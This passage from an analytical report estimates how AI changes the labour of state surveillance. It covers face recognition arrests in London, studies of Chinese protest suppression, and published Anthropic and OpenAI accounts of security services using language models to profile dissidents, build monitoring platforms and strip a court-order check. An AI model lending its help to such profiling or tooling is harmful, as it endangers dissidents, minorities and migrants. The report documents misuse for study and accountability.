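Writing propaganda has a similar cost structure. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated, from reported wages and workloads at Russian operations, that a human-written post cost $0.44 on average. Generating one with a language model cost about a cent. But Musser expected that in most campaigns a person would approve every post, so the saving depended on how much faster people could review drafts than write posts, and on what share of the drafts was usable.

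Suppose that they review five times as fast and can use half the drafts:

($0.44 ÷ 5 + $0.01) ÷ 0.5 = about $0.20 per usable post

That saves a little over half the cost of writing by hand. If only a quarter of the drafts are usable, the cost rises to $0.39 and the saving nearly disappears. Musser estimated that language models would save money once about a quarter of their output was usable, and could cut the cost of producing posts by up to 70 percent if they were highly reliable. Computing has become cheaper since 2023, but that changes the result little because reviewers' wages make up most of the cost. Dropping review altogether would save much more, and Musser thought this workable when a campaign aims only to distract.

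### Every camera in the United States

For cameras, nobody has ever paid the full human cost, because it would be absurd. *I want the deal that the US government got*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a legal brief that counted about 70 million surveillance cameras in the United States in 2018. The Intercept (2020) wrote more cautiously of "tens of millions". If one person watched each of the 70 million cameras at all times:

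70 million × 8,760 hours ÷ 1,800 = about 341 million full-time staff

That is roughly the population of the country. But a guard can watch several screens at once, and with 20 screens each, the job would take 17 million people.

Joh's *A Gig Surveillance Economy* describes an old proposal to protect pipelines, dams and other strategic sites by paying freelance "spotters" $8 to $10 an hour to look at pictures on their home computers and report whether they could see a person or vehicle. If each spotter earned $8 an hour and watched 20 screens, human watching would cost 40 cents per camera-hour. Using software to watch every camera would cost about $6 billion a year at one cent per camera-hour, a price chosen purely for illustration.

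Staff would still have to check the alarms. If each camera produced one false alarm a week and an official took a minute to dismiss it, the system would need about 34,000 reviewers. A government would also have to obtain the footage first, because many of the cameras are privately owned ones in shops and car parks.

### Cases that are hard to classify

A camera that nobody watches adds nothing to coverage, since nobody examines the people who walk past it. It can still change an outcome if those people think they are being watched and behave differently. The camera alone causes that change, so a study would be wrong to credit it to AI.

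The recording may become useful later. Schneier (2026) notes in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* that people can now ask an AI about footage in ordinary language and get answers. An investigator who had to watch a week of video could instead ask when a man with a red bag came by. Coverage rises when someone runs that search, and can then extend back over all the stored footage.

In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, McKenzie says that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year from banks and reads almost none of them. Yet immigration agents search the database about a million times a year. For stored records, it is therefore useful to give both the share that people or software have examined and the share that a search could reach.

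Some staff ignore the system they have. If officers log in each morning, close the list of flagged names and go on their usual rounds, the login records count as use, but coverage hasn't changed. Work per officer may even have fallen slightly. American police must record a purpose when they search Flock Safety's number-plate database, but Sania and colleagues found that they often enter something vague. A reader can tell from such a log that somebody searched, but not whether the search helped to solve a case.

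Some staff approve whatever the system proposes. The best test of whether it is only assisting them is how often they overrule it and how long they take, since a person handles every case either way. If they spend a few seconds on each flag and reject one in a thousand, the system is in effect deciding the cases, even though it has replaced nobody.

Work can also move to people who aren't on the payroll. A police force that dismissed its camera guards and paid Joh's freelance spotters instead would report a fall in staff, although people would still be looking at every picture. The same is true of a government that relies on unpaid informants. A fair count includes everyone's hours, regardless of who employs them or whether they are paid.

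A growing caseload makes replacement easy to miss. Suppose passport applications double at the office with 100 officials, and the software lets the same staff handle them all with no change in payroll. Without the software, the office would have needed another 100 people to keep up, even though the result looks like expansion. Whether it would have hired them or let the queue grow depends on its budget and on how long applicants would put up with waiting.

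## Face recognition and cameras: effects on policing and protest

A street camera with face recognition can lead to an arrest in five steps:

1. Software finds the faces in each frame of video and drops those that are too small, blurred or turned away.
2. It compares each remaining face with the photographs of everyone on a watch list.
3. If it finds a close enough match, it sends an officer an alert.
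4. The officer compares the two pictures, looks at the person and decides whether the match is right.
5. Officers stop the person, check who it is and decide whether to make an arrest.

Software does the first three steps, which people do badly because nobody can memorise thousands of faces and look for all of them in a crowd. Officers do the last two. Police can also start from a recording, for example by searching identity photographs for the face of a protester filmed at a march. They can then arrest the person at home days later.

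Some camera systems respond without sending an officer. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) reports that cameras in parts of rural China work with loudspeakers that correct or remind residents. The loudspeakers can embarrass people into obeying, but they can't detain anyone who ignores them.

### London: about three arrests per 10,000 faces

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has published figures for several of these steps. It usually deploys the technology in a van carrying the cameras and computers, and Bernard reports that 13 British forces use such vans. Deployments in London led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*. Most of those arrested were already wanted, 549 by the courts and 347 by the Met, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition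 use even amid legal challenge*.

South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives figures for the calendar year 2025, and Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* gives figures for Westminster, which has many of the main tourist streets.

| | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | About 3 |
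| London, 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 1,010 | About 3 |
| Westminster, 2025 | Over 1 million | 147 | About 1.5 |

The Westminster total comes from 34 deployments, so an average one scanned about 29,000 faces and led to four arrests.

London's system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, or about one face in 300,000. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers left four of them alone, spoke briefly to the other six and arrested none. The imaginary software in the previous section's screening example wrongly flagged one resident in 100, but it had a harder task, because judging from a file whether somebody is dangerous is much more difficult than judging whether two photographs show the same person. London's low rate of false alerts may also partly reflect a strict setting, and the arrest figures don't show how many wanted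 people the system missed.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether chance is a good explanation depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18, and if three in ten were, about one time in 600.

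London's error rate also gives an idea of what checking alerts would cost on a much larger scale. Suppose that a city of 20 million people scans every resident ten times a day:

200 million ÷ 300,000 = about 670 false alerts a day

If an officer needs ten minutes to clear each false alert, 14 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them all. But the software compares every face with everyone on the watch list, so a longer list creates more chances for a mistake. With a list 100 times as long and the same setting, the city could expect about 67,000 false alerts a day and would need about 1,400 officers to clear them. It could choose a stricter setting, which would produce fewer false alerts but miss more of the people on the list. If it only wanted to know where those people went, it could store the alerts unchecked and accept errors in its records.

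Arrests take more labour than checks. From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met tried out cameras fixed to lampposts and other street structures in Croydon, in south London. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* gives the result as 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of deployment:

173 × 35 minutes = about 101 hours

If, for illustration, ten officers attended at all times, each arrest took almost six hours of police time. That could still be quicker than looking for a wanted person at a series of old addresses. Mounting the cameras on lampposts removed the need for a van, but officers still had to be nearby.

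Crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent during the trial compared with the same months a year earlier, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. This does not show whether the cameras caused the fall, because crime may have fallen just as much in places without them.

These uses of face recognition expand police surveillance more than they replace officers. They let the police check far more faces than officers could on their own, and the figures show no sign of a smaller force.

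The same five steps can serve political repression if a government puts different people on the list. Moscow's Sfera system had led to the detention of 141 protesters by 2022, and police in London made about that many arrests using face recognition every seven weeks in 2025. But a few dozen well-chosen detentions before a public holiday may do more to prevent a demonstration than a thousand arrests of people who missed a court date. The number of arrests is therefore a poor measure of how much political control a system gives a government. Assessing that control requires looking at whether protests become rarer.

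### What happened when Chinese police bought face recognition

The best evidence on that question comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched local unrest with government purchases of face recognition. From a database of worldwide news reports, they took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott, between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 face recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. One, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

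They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy more face recognition technology. They compared prefectures, a level of government between the county and the province, in each quarter of the year. An increase of 18.5 unrest events in one quarter was followed by roughly 0.7 extra face recognition contracts in the next. That is an increase of one standard deviation in unrest, a measure of how widely it varies across prefectures and quarters, followed by an increase of 0.20 standard deviations in contracts. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, so 18.5 more is a very large jump for most places.

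It was harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Comparing prefectures with more and less face recognition would be misleading, because the police buy the most where they expect trouble. A prefecture with a history of protest might have many cameras and many protests even if the cameras prevented some protests.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which police don't control, to address part of this problem. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm or clear skies can affect whether unrest also breaks out in a given prefecture. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select the most useful predictors from 18 weather measurements and their combinations with unrest elsewhere. The weather alone predicted little, but combined with unrest elsewhere, it gave an estimate of how much unrest each prefecture would normally have had in a given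 quarter.

They then checked whether protest-friendly weather produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more face recognition. Leaving out the adjustments for place, date and the size of the local economy, the main result is:

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.01 × AI − 0.23 × weather × AI

In a prefecture with an average amount of face recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where face recognition is one standard deviation above average, the same weather raises unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less.

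They repeated the calculation for other kinds of equipment:

| One standard deviation more of | Effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Face recognition bought by the police | Falls by a quarter |
| Face recognition and cameras combined | Falls by half or more |
| Cameras alone | No detectable change |
| Face recognition bought by banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies | No detectable change |

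The last row tests whether good local government explains the pattern. If well-run local governments both bought modern software and had fewer protests, purchases by hospitals and schools should also have coincided with less unrest, but they didn't. Past unrest and the career prospects of local leaders didn't explain the pattern either.

The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Some of these products were for shops and other commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because governments that fear unrest pay for better software, which helps them prevent unrest.

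### How strong the result is

The main estimate, that police face recognition reduced unrest by about a quarter, is imprecise. The likely range runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The estimate narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, although it passes in the two of four versions that adjust for population. A reader can be fairly confident that face recognition reduced unrest, but much less confident about the size of the reduction.

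The result for face recognition and cameras combined is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. Beraja and colleagues describe the combination as halving the effect of the weather on unrest, although their coefficients imply a cut of more than 60 percent. The same estimates show more unrest in average weather where the police had bought more of both, and less unrest only when the weather is clearly more favourable to protest than usual. The most likely reason is that the police bought the equipment where they expected trouble. Using chance variation in the weather only partly solves this problem, because the police still chose how much equipment to buy.

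The count of unrest is also somewhat uncertain because it comes from news reports. Beraja and colleagues argue that China has generally not censored news of local unrest and that their totals resemble those of Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. They also found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. But if police with better surveillance also became better at keeping small protests out of the news, some of the measured fall in unrest would be due to reduced reporting.

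The main analysis omits contracts signed by provincial governments, which issued almost 40 percent of the public security contracts in Xinjiang. It therefore misses much of what the authorities bought there, where police used the IJOP database. So it probably understates what a government can do with the technology if it accepts a very large number of wrongful detentions.

The data also end in 2020, before language models could read a police file. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI provides part of the state's capacity for coercion, and they say they don't believe China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

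### Fewer recruits and more desk jobs

The study also offers rare evidence on staff. A year after police departments bought more face recognition, they hired fewer officers. In the online appendix, one standard deviation more face recognition goes with 0.072 standard deviations fewer recruits. The average prefecture hired 59 officers a year, and one standard deviation was 85:

0.072 × 85 = about 6 fewer recruits a year, or one in ten

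The share of desk jobs among the new recruits rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. This fits the idea that the software took over some of the watching that patrol officers used to do, while office staff had to deal with its results.

If the effect is real, it meets the definition of replacement, since police forces hired fewer people while unrest did not rise. But the effect is small. A force that hired a tenth fewer recruits every year would be a tenth smaller only after its whole workforce had turned over, which could take decades. The estimate for recruits is also significant only at the 10 percent level, and it does not use the weather, so other explanations are possible. The estimate accounts for local government revenue, but a department might still have paid for its new software with money it would otherwise have spent on recruits, and so hired fewer people even if the software did nothing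 useful.

### Newer studies of cameras, software and patrols

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, is the closest thing to a replication. It uses a much larger set of protests in China (136,330) and a more direct count of cameras. Software searched 8.2 million street-level photographs for cameras at 577,637 locations. Cities that had bought face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The number of cameras alone made no reliable difference to the number of protests across a city.

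The street-level data help to explain why. In the most heavily watched places, cameras reduced protests within about 200 metres, but some protests seem to have moved 200 to 400 metres away. Face recognition is harder to escape by moving if, as the paper argues, the police use it to identify organisers and reach them before a crowd forms. The city-level finding agrees with the earlier result, but it is still a correlation, so it doesn't settle why some cities bought more.

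Cameras do seem to reduce ordinary crime. Feng, Ma and colleagues, in *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, especially crime that is visible in public. To test whether the cameras caused this, they used the number of camera manufacturers already in each city, reasoning that a city with local producers would install more cameras whatever its crime rate. A plausible reason for the contrast with protest is that protesters, unlike thieves, want to be seen and may hope that there are too many of them to punish.

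People may also get used to surveillance. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that it makes people follow everyday rules more closely, partly because they watch themselves and one another. They say this effect weakens as people get used to the cameras and revise their estimate of the risk. If the same happens with protest, a new system would have a larger effect at first than after ten years.

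Guo compared cameras with the people who patrol Chinese neighbourhoods in red armbands or vests. Both were associated with fewer protests. More patrol staff also made it less likely that a complaint would grow into unrest, but more cameras did not. Patrol workers know the residents. When a camera would only record an unhappy family leaving for the provincial capital, they can try to persuade the family not to go, by promising that somebody will look into its complaint or warning it of the consequences of taking the matter further.

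In many neighbourhoods that Guo studied, local authorities make these workers do their job by scoring them out of ten each month. A worker who fails to visit people on the watch list loses one point, and one who lets a complaint turn into collective action loses two to five. Losing points lowers their pay, and they lack the job security of formal government employees.

Technology can tighten this supervision. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, studied 51,611 government contracts, some for watching the public and others for watching the staff. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) reports that grid workers, who patrol residential blocks, must carry phones that track their movements and upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Protests fell in cities that introduced such monitoring. Zhang also argues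 that monitoring staff is cheaper than watching the whole population and more acceptable to the public.

His finding describes a way to weaken the restraint that possible refusal places on a ruler, without replacing anybody. A grid worker who dislikes the job can no longer stay at home and invent a report. The ruler still depends on many workers, but each has less room to neglect an order quietly. Monitoring has less effect on open refusal. If thousands of workers switched off their phones on the same day, the authorities would know at once but would still have to find replacements.

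### Pei's case for labour

Pei argues that surveillance in China depends mainly on labour and organisation, with technology in a supporting role. He told China Leadership Monitor that electronic surveillance mostly captures what people do in public and that they can avoid some of it by leaving their phones at home. Informants are harder to evade, because people don't know which of their colleagues is reporting on them. Local officials and informants also do most of the work of confirming where people on the watch lists are. He thinks people are far better than technology at coordinating the police, universities and neighbourhood committees before a sensitive date.

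He also disputes that technology saves money, because cameras need constant cleaning in a dusty country, data networks break down, and equipment needs regular upgrades. In his interview with Cheung, he said that the system watches known threats but cannot predict unknown ones.

Pei told Cheung that the technology makes Chinese surveillance much more powerful than that of East Germany's Stasi. If someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai, the Shanghai police know where they are as soon as they switch on their phone, whereas the Stasi would have had to send someone to follow them.

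His account and the weather study are compatible, because they answer different questions. Pei asks what the whole system rests on, while Beraja and colleagues measure what changes when the police add more face recognition to the staff they already have. Suppose that a prefecture would have 100 protests a year without any surveillance. Patrols and informants prevent 80 of them, and face recognition then prevents a quarter of the remaining 20:

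100 − 80 = 20 protests

20 × 25% = 5 more prevented

The software has cut protests by a quarter, but the staff have prevented 16 times as many. The software might prevent none without officers to visit the people it identifies.

On cost and staffing, Pei says that technology costs money, while the weather study found less police hiring. Both could be true if the equipment and its upkeep cost more than the wages of six recruits. A government might still prefer the equipment, since police officers might sympathise with protesters.

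Pei also warns that purchasing records show what officials bought, but little about how the systems work or how they fit in with people's work. The warning applies to both the weather study and Zhang's, since a contract can't show whether anyone cleaned the cameras or acted on the alerts. Still, unrest was lower after purchases by police but not after purchases by hospitals and schools, which suggests that at least some of the police systems were in use.

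Surveillance may also reduce what a government spends on keeping people content. Xu (2020) argues that a ruler who can't tell who is likely to rebel has to offer benefits widely, and that digital surveillance lets him identify those people and punish them in advance instead. A government could then save far more on benefits than on police wages. But people who lost their benefits might have new reasons to protest.

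The difference between Pei's emphasis and that of Beraja and colleagues matters most for countries that buy Chinese equipment. Beraja and colleagues later found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Pei expects these buyers to gain some capacity but less control than China has, because they lack the Communist Party and its mostly unpaid informants. If he is right, the same equipment should prevent fewer protests there than in China.

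## Language models as analysts and informants for security services

Cameras record where people go, but security services also want to know what people are planning and with whom. They use analysts and informants to find out. Analysts read and link records about people, for example by noticing that the person who sent an angry letter shares an address with someone who organised a march. Informants talk to people without revealing who they report to. A language model can attempt both jobs, by reading the letter and by writing to its sender under a false name.

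### Copying messages is easier than reading them

A phone network can copy the messages it carries with almost no extra labour, but somebody still has to read the copies. Suppose that a country has 25 million SIM cards and that an analyst needs three minutes to read what one card sends and receives in a day:

25 million × 3 minutes = 1.25 million hours a day

That is a day's work for about 156,000 analysts, far more than the Stasi's full-time staff, not counting any time spent listening to calls.

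Linking records is harder still. Ten thousand reports form about 50 million pairs, and any pair might concern the same person. A card index narrows the search, but only if the clerks spelled the name the same way. A language model can suggest a link from a nickname, a spelling in another alphabet or a description of someone's job, but it can also mistakenly link records about two different people.

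Software that can read reports could make human informants more useful instead of replacing them. If 10 million Chinese informants each sent one short report a month, and an official spent five minutes on each, reading them all would take about 5,600 full-time officials. By Pei's figure, 3 percent of the reports concern political enemies. If software picked out only those, about 170 officials could read them. The software would make mistakes, but a police force that now ignores most of the reports would lose little by trying it.

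A system of this kind usually works in five steps:

1. An ordinary program copies posts, messages or articles.
2. A language model reads them in batches and fills in a form for each, with entries such as the author's location and political views.
3. A database stores the forms so that officials can search and count them.
4. The model writes a report on the results in the office's usual format.
5. An official reads the report and decides what to do.

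Computers have been able to do the first and third steps for decades. Language models can now do the second and fourth, which used to take up most of an analyst's day.

### Chinese offices that automated their daily reports

The most detailed evidence of such systems in use comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It describes surveillance operations that the company found among users of Claude, its language model, between January and July 2026. Anthropic banned the accounts. Its investigators could see the users' requests and Claude's responses, which purchasing records can't show.

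Several of the cases come from Chinese security offices. One city's cyber police unit used Claude to monitor online opinion, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports for supervisors on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and human rights organisations abroad. The bureau also asked it for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

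The bureau then wrote up its procedure as a manual for using AI, including an instruction telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The manual lets colleagues who know nothing about language models repeat the work. Its existence suggests that the bureau expected to continue, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bureau's staff followed the instructions.

In another case, Anthropic has medium confidence that the user was a contractor with government clients. Each day, his system took in between 15 and a little over 30 foreign news articles, scored each for political sensitivity, rewrote it in official terminology and produced briefings with little human help. At five minutes an article, one person who knew the languages could read 30 in two and a half hours. Including the writing, the system probably saved the work of one or two people.

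One office collects intelligence on religious groups, including Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong. In its summary of trends, Anthropic says this unit once had many teams of analysts but has shrunk to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. If this is true, it would be the clearest known case of a language model replacing surveillance staff.

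Anthropic's fuller account of the case supports less than that. It describes one operator who ran four lines of work at once and used Claude "to do the work of a team of analysts". It doesn't say how many analysts there used to be, when they left or whether they moved to other duties. Nor does it say how much work an investigation involves, which makes an enormous difference. Take 3,000 investigations a month, and 150 working hours a month for each analyst:

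3,000 × 2 hours = 6,000 hours, or 40 analysts

3,000 × 10 minutes = 500 hours, or 3 to 4 analysts

Both would fit the phrase "thousands of investigations". The operator clearly produced more work than one person could have alone, but anywhere from zero to several dozen jobs may have disappeared.

In another case, a police academy student used Claude to produce a report that named ten private citizens for what Chinese security officials call "control". Depending on the person, this meant stopping them from delivering a petition, summoning them for a coercive talk, or closely watching their movements and communications. Writing such a report takes minutes, but carrying it out would require 50 people if local authorities gave each of the ten the team of five watchers that Pei describes.

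### Engineers in Mali and Iran

In Mali, AI mostly saved programming work. A single consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, the platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and phone calls. It can also recognise a person's voice on different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings.

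A language model writes a dossier on any phone number that an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the consultant had the check for a court order removed from the part of the platform that writes dossiers. The intelligence service runs the platform on its own computers with a locally installed model, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the design but didn't shut down the finished product.

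Claude helped write the software, and Anthropic calls Claude the project's "primary engineering workforce". With its help, one willing person was enough to build a platform that would otherwise probably have needed a team of engineers, any of whom could have refused the job or told a journalist about it. The evidence that the platform also saves analysts' labour is weaker. It can produce dossiers without anyone reading the messages, but Anthropic doesn't report how many dossiers the service has requested, who reads them or whether arrests followed.

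Two linked units in Iran also used Claude for programming. They worked for what Anthropic believes are paramilitary and domestic security agencies, and both sent their results to a central system called Arman. Its file on each person has fields for a national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab headed "action". One unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman. The other, in the city of Qom, used Claude to make several surveillance tools, including a browser extension disguised as a guide to prayer times. A member of the unit used the extension to collect the identities of social network users in bulk.

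The unit that built the interface also had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets, and the analysis singled out 39 accounts belonging to opponents of the government and Iranians abroad. The number of tweets sounds like far too many for people to read. But at ten seconds each:

155,216 × 10 seconds = about 431 hours

That is about a quarter of one person's working year. The same unit claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. Anthropic's account does not show how many of those profiles the unit could have produced without AI.

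A commercial system for the same region never got past its pilot. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it links to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leanings and social group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a certainty rating for each answer. The system then wrote briefings in formal Arabic with separate results for different Gulf nationalities. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real people before the ban.

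### Cheaper surveillance, but of whom?

In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The Chinese and Iranian cases mostly support him, since Hong Kong democrats, Tibetans, Uyghurs, Falun Gong followers and Iranian exiles were targets long before language models existed.

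Lower costs can still change who gets a file within those groups. The Chinese religious affairs office profiled an instructor at a college linked to Falun Gong, and other targets were private citizens. Earlier analysts may have written files on such people too, but an office short of staff would study cardinals and exiled leaders first. Mali is a clearer exception, because a system that collects from every SIM card doesn't begin with a list of targets.

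Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they can't show how common this kind of work is. The cases also exclude every government that uses another company's model or runs its own. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open models after Anthropic interfered with their work.

### Plans, proposals and 300 operators

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published similar reports, but they mostly cover surveillance systems that somebody wanted to build or sell. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who wrote sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool, which they claimed sent reports on protests in Western countries to the Chinese security services. They also corrected the tool's code, which relied mainly on a small open-weight model from Meta rather than an OpenAI model.

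OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two proposals. One was for a "probe" that would search six social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. The other was for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when Uyghurs they considered high-risk were travelling. The following year, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a group of users asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send alerts. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data.

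OpenAI could not confirm that anyone used these systems, so they don't pass the first of the five questions. But the proposals do show that people around the Chinese police want systems that combine travel, police and social media records, which is work that analysts do.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains the account with the most information about staff. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on covert online operations, mostly propaganda and harassment. According to one report, 300 people in the user's province worked on these operations, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams also used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and write documents. OpenAI couldn't verify these claims. If they are true, the operations had added AI but still had a large staff.

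The user's teams mostly ran Chinese open-weight models on local computers. An American company can't see this work unless someone involved also uses its product, as this user did to polish his reports. The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI therefore probably miss most of what Chinese agencies do with language models.

### Prosecutors who must explain why they disagree

Chinese documents fill part of that gap. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, used government purchasing documents, company filings and job advertisements to trace the use of AI in policing, courts and prisons. In Anhui province, prosecutors began using an AI system in April 2025 for cases of theft, intentional injury, traffic accidents and dangerous driving. It reportedly cut their case review time by 50 to 70 percent.

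A prosecutor who needs half the time per case can review twice as many cases, and one who saves 70 percent can review about three times as many. The AI assists prosecutors here, and the study doesn't report whether the province now employs fewer of them or brings more prosecutions.

Shanghai's software, which reviews evidence and recommends sentences, also affects how freely prosecutors can decide. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the software recommends prosecution, or who prefers probation when it recommends prison, has to explain the choice and complete an approval form. His superiors have a record of every such disagreement. Agreeing requires no explanation, so a prosecutor with a long queue of cases has a reason to agree even when he has doubts.

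Language also limits these systems. Ryan and colleagues report that commercial models handle the languages of China's minorities too poorly for effective monitoring, because companies gain little from serving such small markets. The Chinese state is therefore paying for models that can understand Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean in text, audio and video, and has begun to test some of them. Until these models work well, the authorities need people who can read the languages of some of the groups they watch most closely.

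### American immigration enforcement

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) buys software that scans social media and links government records. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) found a five-year, $5.7 million contract for licences to use Zignal Labs, a monitoring platform that the Pentagon and the Israeli military also use. Neowin's *ICE now using AI software that can search eight billion social media* reports that the licences go to the agency's investigators and repeats the claim that the platform scans 8 billion posts a day.

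General (2026), in *ICE records show $300 million expansion of surveillance tools under Trump*, reports that ICE also planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to watch social media from centres in Vermont and Southern California. They would work in shifts, almost around the clock, and turn posts, photographs and online connections into leads.

Suppose that these 30 people had to check everything that Zignal found, at 30 minutes a lead:

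30 × 40 hours = 1,200 hours a week, or 2,400 leads

8 billion × 7 = 56 billion posts a week

56 billion ÷ 2,400 = about 23 million posts for every lead

The software would have to discard all but one in every 23 million posts before a person saw anything. Analysts could correct a bad lead, but they would have no way of noticing the posts the software had wrongly discarded. The number of posts scanned is also a poor measure of coverage, because a search for one phrase scans billions of posts without usefully examining their authors.

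Language models have a more definite role in handling tips. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, listed more than 200 uses of AI that it had introduced or was developing. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, says this was almost 40 percent more than in July 2025. One entry describes software from the data company Palantir that uses commercial language models to review, sort and translate tips. The tips still come from people, including members of the public.

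Another Palantir tool, ELITE, finds addresses in records and warrants. It draws on data from other parts of the government, including the health department, and puts possible targets for deportation on a map. Each target has a file and a score for how likely the address is to be right, which helps agents avoid wasted visits. Agents can choose to raid neighbourhoods with many targets. ELITE saves agents from looking people up one by one, but they still have to visit the addresses in person.

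| What ICE bought | Cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Zignal Labs licences | $5.7 million over five years | Monitoring social media for investigators |
| ImmigrationOS, from Palantir | $30 million | Finding people to deport, tracking departures and organising removals |
| All Palantir contracts | $81 million in 2025, $97 million in 2026 | Linking and analysing records |
| Hootsuite and Talkwalker | Just under $1 million over three years | Following public discussion and sorting messages to the agency |

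The figure for ImmigrationOS comes from the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, and the Palantir totals come from campaign groups whose findings appear in Truthout's *New Report Highlights Growing Partnership Between Surveillance Tech and ICE*. Not every contract for social media software is for watching individuals. Biometric Update's *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* quotes the reseller of Hootsuite as saying that its customer is ICE's public affairs office and that the terms of use forbid surveillance of individuals. But the product can detect unusual activity and recognise objects in pictures, so whether it is used to watch individuals depends on ICE keeping to the terms.

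ICE was paying for more software and more analysts at the same time, which suggests it was expanding. This makes sense if the software finds more leads than the existing staff can follow up.

### The five questions applied to analysts

| System | In use? | What people still do | Staff or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese religious affairs office | Yes | One operator directs the work | Far fewer analysts, according to Anthropic, but no numbers |
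| Lakana 360 in Mali | Installed | Officers choose the phone numbers | Collects from about 25 million SIM cards |
| The two Iranian units | Yes | Staff run the tools and use the files | 6,388 people profiled in a year, with AI's share unknown |
| S2T platform | Pilot only | – | – |
| Anhui prosecutors | Yes | Prosecutors handle each case | 50 to 70 percent less time per case, effect on staff unknown |
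| ICE monitoring | Yes | Analysts check leads and agents make arrests | Nearly 30 more analysts planned |

Four of the six systems were clearly in use, and only one comes with a claim that staff numbers fell. The fourth question, about outcomes, can't be answered for any of the six. Anthropic can see a user draft a file on a petitioner, but not whether the police later visit her. ICE arrests and deports people, but none of these sources gives the number it found through a language model. Without a count of outcomes, nobody can work out how many of them AI caused.

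For analysts, the evidence is strongest on how much work gets done. One person with a language model can now translate, summarise and file material that would have occupied several people. The evidence on whether security services will employ fewer people as a result still rests almost entirely on one sentence in Anthropic's summary.

### Recruiting informants in a language the recruiter can't speak

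An informant's work is harder to automate, because the other person can answer back, become suspicious or stop replying. In the most developed case in Anthropic's account, a Chinese-speaking user tried to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. China regards these units as terrorists. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

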